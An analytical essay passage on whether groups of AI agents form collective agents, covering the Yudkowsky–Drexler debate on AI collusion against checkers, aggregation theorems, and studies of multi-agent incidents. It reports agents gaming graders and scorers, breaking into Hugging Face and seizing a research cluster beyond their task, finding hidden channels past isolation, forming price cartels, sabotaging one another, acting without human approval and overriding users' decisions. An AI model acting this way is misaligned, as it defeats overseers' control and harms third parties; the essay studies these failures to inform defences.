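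Drexler says this argument does not assume limited intelligence. A superintelligent critic might infer, without exchanging any messages, that similar systems exist and would be willing to collude. But he argues that it would also infer that different systems exist, including some tasked with exposing collusion, and would conclude that joining in was risky.

### Where they part

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree most directly about prediction. Yudkowsky's designer and checker each have to know, or guess with some confidence, how the other decides. Drexler wants developers to deny them that knowledge. It is hard to say whether developers could do this with a superintelligence, which might infer a great deal from very little. But a checker that is only 60 per cent sure of the designer's commitment may still prefer to report the trap, especially if it expects developers to shut down any system they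 catch lying.

Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether opposed goals would keep AI systems from cooperating. Drexler would reward the critic for exactly what harms the designer, so that within the exercise one system's gain is the other's loss and they have nothing to bargain over. Yudkowsky thinks today's training methods can't give two systems goals so precisely opposed. If either has any goal beyond its score, both might prefer some outcome outside the exercise, such as taking control of the scoring.

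This dispute stems from a disagreement about what goals the systems would have. An offer of half the universe would tempt only a system whose goals extend that far. Drexler expects most useful systems to have tasks of limited scope and duration, such as translating a text or criticising a plan, and argues that even a superintelligent system can have a goal like that. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones that arrive soon afterwards. Drexler thinks they could, by designing and testing defences. One can accept both Yudkowsky's conclusion about agents with boundless goals and Drexler's about systems with narrow tasks, and the question is then which kind developers will build.

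### What a coalition would want

Even if the designer and the checker struck a bargain, they might not count as one agent. By Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, they would be one agent only if some goal explained what they do together. Two mathematical results bear on whether such a goal would exist.

The economist John Harsanyi proved the first in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group, and the group itself, chooses between gambles by maximising expected utility, and that they all assign the same probabilities to events. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity: if all the members are indifferent between two gambles, so is the group, and if some prefer one and none objects, the group prefers it too. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

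W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + ... + w_nU_n

with fixed positive weights (a constant can be added, but it makes no difference to any choice).

For example, suppose a staple factory is worth 10 to the designer and nothing to the checker, a paper clip factory is worth 10 to the checker and nothing to the designer, and a factory that makes both is worth 6 to each. With equal weights, the plans score 10, 10 and 12, so the coalition builds the mixed factory. If the designer's weight is three times the checker's, the plans score 30, 10 and 24, so the coalition builds the staple factory. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which would presumably reflect how strong each party was when they bargained.

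Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't show that a coalition will become an agent. It assumes that the group already chooses as consistently as a single agent, and works out what the group's goal must then be. Roberts's theorem about VCG gives a similar formula for the goal of a group that pays its members to be honest.

The assumption of shared probabilities matters a great deal. In 2017 the AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out what happens without it. Call a plan *efficient* if no other plan is better for one member, by that member's own estimate, without being worse for another. Critch showed that an efficient plan chooses, at every stage, whatever maximises

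Σ_i w_i P_i(h) E_i(U_i | h)

where h is everything observed so far, P_i(h) is the probability that member i originally gave to those observations, and E_i is the member's expectation now. Each member's starting weight w_i is thus multiplied by how well that member predicted events. Members whose predictions come true gain influence over what the group does next.

A bet between two agents, A and B, shows how this works. They will share 100 hours of computing tomorrow. Tonight a program will either pass or fail a test that has no effect on what the hours are worth to either of them. A puts the chance of a pass at 80 per cent, and B puts it at 20 per cent. Each agent's utility is the natural logarithm of its hours, so each extra hour adds less utility than the one before.

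| | Hours for A and B if it passes | Hours for A and B if it fails | Utility A expects | Utility B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal split** | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| **Bet** | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 | 4.10 | 4.10 |

Both agents prefer the bet because each expects to win it. If they start with equal weights and the program passes, A's weight becomes 0.8 and B's becomes 0.2, and the efficient division gives them hours in that proportion. If they make the same bet on a second program and it also passes, the weights become 0.64 and 0.04, a ratio of 16 to 1, and A gets 94 of the next 100 hours.

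No fixed weighted sum of the two agents' goals explains this plan. A single agent that valued A's hours and B's hours in a constant proportion would divide them the same way whatever the test showed. An observer could invent a more unusual goal, on which A's hours matter more after a pass, but allowing such goals makes it too easy to find a goal for any group. The invented goal would also change with the members' beliefs. If A had initially put the chance of a pass at 50 per cent, the efficient plan would have given it 71 hours after a pass instead of 80.

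When members do share beliefs, each observation multiplies all their weights by the same number, so their proportions stay the same and the coalition has a fixed goal, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Yudkowsky has a reason to expect something close to this among very capable systems, because he thinks reality corrects their false beliefs but not their goals. They should therefore come to agree about the world while still having different goals. Drexler's designs make shared beliefs less likely, because they give each system different information and limit what it can pass on.

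Neither result is very reassuring for people outside the coalition. A bettor who loses has a reason to abandon the deal, so the deal lasts only if the members can bind themselves to it, as Yudkowsky expects they can. A coalition bound this way could be just as hard to divide as one with a fixed goal, and it would be harder to predict, since its priorities would depend on which members had been right.

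### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents cooperated against the intentions of their developer, OpenAI, though they were far from superintelligent. OpenAI gives its own account of the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some found they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

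OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examine the records for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

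Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

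About half of the messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could classify passed on information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. The agents also shared tools, research notes and login credentials. Some looked for weaknesses, some searched for credentials and some coordinated the others. The agent that founded the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments.

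The agents were less organized than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests when it calls the result a sprawling hierarchy with a new boss. Even while the new boss was active, it sent only about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause and, in at least one case, accidentally impersonated another agent.

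In their reasoning, agents called the group a "swarm" or a "collective" and its members "peers". Some put the group ahead of their own tasks by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters pressured those who hesitated. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay, was told to honour its commitment, and seems to have done so.

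Some agents dissented, but their dissent rarely had much effect. OpenAI describes some that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left, and others that tried to stop a transfer of private data. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed it as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. Many recognised that they were going beyond their task. One noted this and carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

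The records behind these findings were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. The researchers warn that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated or described their motives too charitably.

### One agent or 1,200?

AI safety researcher David Krueger, interviewed in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, compares AI swarms to a bee colony, which he thinks may be best viewed as a single mind. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, instead compares the Hugging Face agents to a tribe. Birds in a flock only react to their neighbours, whereas these agents developed norms, made sacrifices and created institutions that outlasted individual members. Morris's comparison fits the records better, but a tribe can do all of this without being an agent.

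On List and Pettit's account, the group has a fairly good claim to being an agent. It had a purpose, which was to find a way past the scorer, and a shared record of what it had learned. When one approach failed, it tried others. Its belief about the scorer was false, but agents can have false beliefs. The handover also comes close to the test of replacing an organisation's manager halfway through, since the work continued under an agent that had not been there at the start.

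The group did much worse on Pettit's requirement of a voice, because nobody had the authority to speak for it. One agent paused over an unauthorised step, then went ahead because another agent had posted the word "GO". A group whose members act on any message they see would not be able to keep many agreements. Late in the period, agents began to sign messages so that others could check who had sent them, but only about 19 did so.

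Shared-intention accounts fit some of the group's behaviour. Agents could see that others had read their messages, and rules about holding back or vetoing a step helped their plans to mesh, much as Bratman requires. The demand that a hesitant volunteer honour its commitment fits Gilbert's account. The chimpanzees Tomasello describes fought over the meat once they had caught a monkey, while Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents free-riding on others' work. But one agent's passing score took nothing away from another agent, so they had nothing comparable to fight over.

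The hardest question is whether the group's goal explains anything that the members' goals don't. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and only 21 as wanting to help peers or the collective. If nearly every member wanted to get past the scorer for its own sake, a forecaster could have predicted much of the attack by working out what one such agent would do and multiplying by 700. A common goal is not enough to make a group agent, as the example of two agents who both choose 0 showed.

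The experiments in which agents risked their own tasks are better evidence, because the two explanations predict different behavior there. An agent that cared only about its own score would never volunteer. Yet most volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their chances, so they were giving up little. The agent that invented one kind of experiment withdrew its own attempt minutes before finishing because it decided that the risk to its task was too high. Another gave up a very large remaining budget after the others urged it to. The group's goal seems to have influenced its members, but unevenly.

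The records also show a case, absent from Riedl's guessing game, in which news that reached one member changed what the whole group did. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and posted it. Participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within hours. This is strong evidence that the group was integrated, but weaker evidence of a group goal, since each agent may simply have seen a better chance for itself.

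For a few days, the group seems to have been a loose group agent centred on some coordinators, with hundreds of other agents that joined for their own reasons. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators, probably because something outside the group shut them down. The attack soon weakened. This suggests that the group depended on its coordinators, but the loss of so many ordinary members at the same time might also explain the decline.

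The incident partly supports both Yudkowsky and Drexler. The agents cooperated without proofs about one another's programs or verifiable commitments, so cooperation may need much less intelligence than Yudkowsky's premises suggest. OpenAI thinks the behaviour generalised from training in which agents work together through an approved tool and other agents really are partners. But nearly all the conditions in Drexler's left-hand column were present. The agents were mostly copies with similar tasks, they could see one another's messages for days, and those that withdrew did nothing to stop the rest. The only obstacles were the number of agents and the isolation that OpenAI had intended. Drexler's argument still stands, but the agents removed one of his safeguards themselves, so developers who rely on limited communication now have to expect systems to look for channels they weren't given.

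### Formation, drift and selection

Groups like this one may become more dangerous as models improve. In August 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* by its strategist Will Anderson. He argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them.

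*Formation* is the most developed part of the argument. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help. Suppose that 100 agents out of 1,000 have ambitious goals and 30 per cent of those get stuck, compared with 1 per cent of the other 900. Then 30 of the 39 agents looking for partners are ambitious, although ambitious agents make up a tenth of the population. Anderson notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident mostly sought one another out after getting stuck, as the argument predicts. But they were stuck because the test contained impossible tasks, and their goal was only to pass it. Anderson expects the link between being stuck and being ambitious to strengthen as models become able to do most modest tasks alone.

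*Drift* concerns what happens inside a swarm. If members occasionally pick up new goals, the members with more ambitious goals will want more influence and will try harder to spread those goals. Anderson calls this part more speculative and concedes that the incident counts against it, because the swarm kept to its modest aim throughout. It is also unclear whether an ambitious goal would spread any better than a modest one if members promoted both equally hard.

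The swarm's methods did become more ambitious, though. OpenAI found that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the collective. In the days after the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A group with a small goal can evidently cause great harm if it doesn't limit the means it uses.

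*Selection* would work between swarms. If developers or accidents keep destroying swarms, the survivors will be the best hidden and the most persistent, and Anderson expects them to be more ambitious too. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the software store on 6 July, and agents had created a new one by 8 July. However, the new board's founder seems to have had the idea without knowing about the old one. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents were already using such boards, so a habit of the model probably survived the wipe, rather than the group or its goal.

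Persistence doesn't require ambition either, since an agent can persist at a task as mundane as editing a spreadsheet. More worryingly, Anderson suggests that records of such incidents will end up in training data and make later models more likely to form swarms, though he doesn't expect a large effect. Developers could test for this effect by giving successive models the same impossible task and an unguarded place to leave notes, then counting how many write to one another.

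## When a group behaves worse than its members, and what changes it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face formed a group even though OpenAI had tried to prevent it. But a group can also behave worse than its members when a developer assembles it on purpose and every agent keeps to its role. Anderson describes two possible explanations for the decline in the Hugging Face case, and they apply to deliberately assembled groups too. Contact with the group may have made each member behave worse, or the group may have been an agent in its own right with worse goals than its members. A developer can sometimes improve a group's conduct without knowing which is true, because some remedies work either way.

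### Consultancies and software teams

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with organisations whose members ran on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks were to write a consultancy proposal. The researchers modelled these tasks on conduct for which US federal agencies had penalised companies, such as discriminatory lending and cheating on emissions tests. The remaining two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other selected which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

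In the consultancies, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received the same list of roles and was told to simulate a discussion among them. Seven models from different companies then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics grade measured only how well a proposal fitted the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

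With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the single agents' ethics grades were 2.92 points higher on average. Single agents refused more often, and refusals earned high ethics grades, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written each one also preferred the single agents' work, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the models' grades, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

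In one task, a bank wanted more profit from customers who often refinanced their loans or paid late fees, many of them poor or from minorities. A single agent refused and proposed clearer loan terms and lessons in managing money, which scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation of agents proposed finding such customers by postcode and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators, which scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. Some of its members had raised ethical concerns, but these mainly added paperwork to the proposal.

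Shen and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the division of labour was one cause. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, did those jobs without considering the ethics of the whole. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation saying the program should limit misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked likely misinformation higher. False stories made up 88 per cent of the program's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent's program.

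Objectors also lost influence because other agents ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. The communication director therefore heard mostly from agents that were willing to help. In effect, the organisation's aggregation rule dropped objectors' votes. If each of five agents independently refuses a task 40 per cent of the time, an organisation that continues as long as one of them is willing will refuse only 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, of the time. Copies of one model don't refuse independently, so the real figure would be higher, but it would still be below 40 per cent unless they always refused together.

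The narrow jobs and the lost objections explain much of what led to the proposals, without assuming that the organisation had a bad goal that its members lacked. The news team was arguably too little of an agent, because it had adopted an aim and a program that worked against that aim, and had no procedure for noticing the contradiction. List and Pettit would expect a group agent to repair such a contradiction.

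Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar gap, but not every model did. With GPT-4.1, single agents and organisations both received low ethics grades. GPT-5-Mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly, which made their organisations less effective than single agents. Claude's principles are an odd standard for OpenAI's models, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published specification, and again found differences in only some tasks. They claim only that in some realistic settings, a model's good behaviour alone doesn't carry over to an organisation of its copies.

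### Members who would each wait for approval

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible alone can form a group that is not corrigible.

They start from a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. An agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The person knows the action's true value u but sometimes chooses badly, and approves it with probability

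e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a higher β means a more erratic person. If β is 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time. Waiting therefore protects the agent from some of its own mistakes but exposes it to some of the person's. Suppose the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Agrawal and colleagues show that it is willing to wait exactly when

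|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent waits if it is unsure enough whether an action is good. It acts if it is confident the action is good, and switches itself off if it is confident the action is bad.

In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's is worth −0.48. With a variance of 1 and a β of 1, an agent waits if μ is at most 0.5, so each would wait if the other campaign were off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40 per cent of the first campaign's value plus 60 per cent of the second's. The table shows the value each agent expects, with the first agent's listed first.

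| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent is off, the first does best by waiting (0.49 against 0.48). If the second waits, the first does better by acting (0.41 against 0.39), and then the second does better by acting too (0.10 against 0.03). The only equilibrium in the table is the top left cell, where both launch without approval. Each agent sees a risk that a manager with a free choice will run only the other campaign, which that agent expects to lose money. Both agents want the firm to profit and disagree only about which campaign is good.

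Agrawal and colleagues also prove that this can't happen if the value of both actions together is simply the sum of their separate values. An agent then adds the same amount whatever the others do, so its reasons for waiting don't change. Otherwise, when the other agent acts, what counts is the agent's *marginal contribution*, the value of both actions minus the value of the other's alone. For the first advertising agent this is

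0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂)

The agent expects this to be about 0.38, with a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting falls to 0.16, so the agent is now too confident to wait.

The margins in this example are small, because both agents start just inside the limit. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining the two values. In an earlier version of the paper, they give a simpler case with larger margins, in which two countries' cyber-defence systems detect the same threat. Each system scores 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. If only one acts, it scores 4 and the other scores 2. Each system does best by matching the other's choice, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. A reliable promise to wait would solve the countries' problem, but it wouldn't help the advertising firm, because the first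 agent there prefers to act even when it is certain that the second will wait.

The firm could reward agents for waiting together, give each campaign its own budget so that the campaigns' combined value is roughly the sum of their individual values, or remove the agents' ability to launch anything without approval. These measures all change the agents' surroundings. The firm can use them without assuming that the group is itself an agent, because Agrawal and colleagues define a group's corrigibility by what its members choose in equilibrium.

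A group can also have a dangerous ability that none of its members has. Suppose one agent can read patients' records but can't send messages outside a hospital, and another can send messages but can't read the records. They could leak a record only by working together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that when an ability requires two others jointly, as here, checking each agent separately can't guarantee that the group is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of agents that message one another, and notes that the whole system is just a bigger agent. "Agent" is a technical term there and doesn't imply that the system has its own goals. Developers can likewise test a group as one unit without deciding whether it is a group agent.

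### Review by fellow members

An obvious remedy is to have members check one another's work. This changes the rule for combining their contributions, because nothing enters the product until a second agent approves it.

Shen and colleagues' software teams already worked this way, and it did little good. Reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the change without comparing it with their own work. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of ranking to approve it. The ranking agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suspect that reviewers can make matters worse, because each agent then assumes that another is responsible for ethics.

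Shen and colleagues conclude that simple review doesn't close the gap, because the gap appeared in teams that had review. But they report no comparison with similar teams that lacked it, so review may have narrowed the gap somewhat or widened it. A better test would add that comparison and include reviewers that receive the whole task, with its ethical limits, and can block a change that breaks those limits. They mention monitor agents and rules for the whole organisation as ideas for future work.

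Copies of one model tend to fail together, so Anderson recommends monitors that run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

Changing the group's structure seems to matter even less. Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat groups and groups with a central hub, and found that structure had little effect on the gap. The members' instructions mattered more. When only some agents were prompted to ignore ethics, the consultancy never achieved the best available trade-off between business and ethics. A few such agents lowered the ethics grade without a proportionate gain for the business.

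### What members can see of one another

A developer who can't change the members or their incentives may still be able to control what they see. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six games for 20 rounds each. By default, each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round. The researchers then added links that each let one agent see another's past actions, ranging from no links to all 90 possible links. The agents could not send messages.

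In the public-goods game, each agent can contribute up to 20 points, and every point it contributes gives all ten agents half a point. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 100 points, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But an agent loses half a point on every point it contributes, so it does best by contributing nothing while the others contribute everything. The table compares this game with the other five.

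| | What the group needs | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|
| **Number guessing** | Guesses that add up to a hidden number | Helps |
| **Exploration** | Someone to test an unknown option for everyone | Helps |
| **Joint hunt** | All ten to join, or the hunt fails | No clear effect |
| **Public goods** | Contributions that cost the giver | Harms |
| **Crowded bar** | Some agents to stay away | Harms |
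| **Public goods with a minimum** | Enough contributions to reach a threshold | Harms overall |

Ilami and Heydari explain the pattern by imitation. Agents that see more of one another copy one another more, so whatever most of them are doing spreads. This is useful when the behaviour that attracts each agent also helps the group, and harmful when it doesn't. In the public-goods game, mostly low contributions spread, and the group did best with no links between agents. In the crowded bar, agents instead tended to avoid what they saw others do. When many of them react to the same information, too many can go or stay away at once.

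More information didn't steadily improve or worsen results in any game. In the public-goods game with a minimum, the group's total score fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with about 40, recovered to 3,572 with more links, and then dropped to 2,793 when every agent could see every other. Ilami and Heydari think that links spread free-riding but also help agents reach the threshold together, and that the balance between these effects shifts as links increase.

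How the links were arranged mattered mainly in the three games where more links did harm. With 40 links, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, where the group scored 13 to 33 per cent lower than in the best arrangement. Theories of human cooperation often predict the opposite, because clusters can protect cooperators from people who exploit them. These agents didn't compete to survive, and each cluster seems to have settled into its own bad habits.

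The results come from one small model. If the type of game made no difference, three games would still separate this neatly from the other three by chance one time in 20. The rules of a game don't determine which behavior will spread. More generous agents might copy one another's generosity, and more links between them would then help. A developer would have to test her own agents before deciding how much to show them.

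Too little information can also make well-meaning agents fail. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, asked agents representing different people to arrange meetings. In one test, a professor's agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a time that suited seven teaching assistants, whose agents ran on GPT-5.4. When it held each conversation in isolation, it couldn't combine the replies, and all ten runs failed. When it could see all its conversations together, nine of ten succeeded. But in another test, this wider access led the professor's agent to send students updates about other people's meetings.

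Some problems remained even when agents could see everything. When students each wanted a separate meeting, the professor's agent usually assigned times in the order they were requested and wouldn't move an earlier booking to fit in a later one. In a group chat, agents needed far fewer messages but sometimes talked over one another, because they all tried to answer everything. Chugh and colleagues call for shared rules about who should speak and when, and for ways to investigate and penalise agents that break them.

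Controlling what agents see changes their surroundings and works through their tendency to imitate, so explaining its effect doesn't require assuming that the group is an agent. The operator, not the group, wants the total score to be high.

### A rule that nobody enforced

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a September 2026 study in which Google DeepMind asked 100 Gemini agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could exchange messages, post on a public board and read a shared library. An automatic grader checked each proof, and the system added accepted proofs to the library. Google DeepMind warned the agents that any attempt to get around the grader would earn no credit, but only the grader enforced this.

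In about an hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one discovered a flaw in the grader, and its false proofs went into the library as examples for everyone else. Within half an hour, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Nine agents cheated from the start, and five more joined in after first refusing. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed.

The five converts had reasons to change their minds. They could see that cheats went unpunished, and one concluded that the warning was a bluff. Each problem also went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so honest agents had fewer and fewer problems left to work on.

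The objectors soon outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. They checked the library, warned others, organised a boycott and asked the organisers to cancel the false proofs and reopen the problems. They sent complaints through what they believed was a line to the organisers, but nobody read the messages until the run was over. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human. One possible reason for the difference is that DeepMind's agents had an official place to complain.

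Even if somebody had enforced the warning, it would have been a weak deterrent. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of solving a hard problem honestly, and the organisers catch a cheat with probability q. If a cheat who is caught merely gets no credit for that problem, cheating earns 1 − q on average and honesty earns 0.05. Honesty pays better only if the organisers catch more than 95 per cent of cheats. If a cheat also loses five credits from earlier work, cheating earns

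(1 − q) − 5q = 1 − 6q

and honesty pays better once q is above about 16 per cent. The objectors had already identified false proofs in a library that recorded them all, so q could have been high. What they lacked was any power to impose a penalty.

DeepMind's researchers don't think a better grader is enough, since agents looking for flaws can be faster and more persistent than the people fixing them. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. They recommend that groups of agents have rules, penalties that increase with repeated offences, and a way for members to help make the rules. These proposals are plausible, but the study didn't test them. Members could also abuse a power to punish, for example by accusing a rival to reopen a problem the rival had solved. The organisers would need to record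 whose accusations turned out to be right and penalise false ones.

Penalties imposed by the organisers, like payments for truthful reports, change the members' surroundings and require no group agent. If the members make and enforce the rules themselves, the rule that combines their judgments changes too. For example, if any 20 agents could suspend a proof until someone had checked it, the 24 objectors could have acted for the group even though most members had noticed nothing. This procedure would bring the group closer to List's conditions for a moral agent, because an objection could change what the group did. Rules that members make and enforce themselves might therefore help to create a group agent, even where none existed before.

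The study also complicates the advice to show agents less, because the library that spread the cheating also let the objectors discover it. In Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game, an agent that saw others contribute little could respond only by changing its own contribution. Visibility might do more good where agents can also penalise what they see, which an experiment could test by adding fines to the same game.

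### Changing the model

Some group behaviour persists even when a developer restricts communication. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and instructed each to maximise its own profit. In a single round, a seller can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the others, so competition should push the price down towards the wholesale price. Over many rounds, a seller that undercuts its rivals can expect them to do the same, so all the sellers may earn more by keeping prices high.

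Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Restricting communication has only a limited effect here because sellers in a market can hardly hide their prices.

Each seller had its own reason to avoid a price war, which could explain why the sellers may look like one agent maximising their joint profit. An experimenter could test whether they are one agent by giving one seller lower costs than the rest. A single agent would send every customer to that seller, whereas sellers pursuing their own profits would try to keep their market shares.

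Developers can change how a group behaves by training its members differently. Anderson reports similar conduct in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, where some Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Making agents harder to exploit may therefore also make them treat others worse.

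Shen and colleagues also repeated their tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower the organisations scored on ethics than the single agents, and how much higher they scored on business. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| | Ethics deficit, Opus 4.1 | Ethics deficit, Opus 4.5 | Business lead, Opus 4.1 | Business lead, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
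| **News** | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Sepsis** | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The new model nearly closed both gaps in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, ethics scores rose by about 0.21 for both single agents and organisations, so the gap stayed the same. In the car plant and election tasks, a few of the Opus 4.5 organisations still produced proposals with very low ethics grades, which averages can hide.

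Anthropic found large differences between models when agents had incompatible instructions. In each run, three copies of one model had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work.

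How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model and counted a truce only when all three agents agreed to a solution. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of trials. In most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict was still going when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the successful trials, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

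Greater ability doesn't reliably lead to restraint, though. In some runs, Mythos agents won by force before reversing their actions and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic thinks an agent's skill at carrying out tasks is separate from its willingness to consider others, and that a more capable model can use force sooner.

The users may also not have wanted a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and when it won, the other two stopped following their users' instructions. The three agents had found a procedure for making a group decision and kept to the result, which is much of what Pettit requires of a group agent. But they had made a decision that belonged to the users who gave them the conflicting instructions. An experimenter could test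 whether a model would leave such a decision to its users by giving the agents a person to contact and counting how often they ask before holding the contest.
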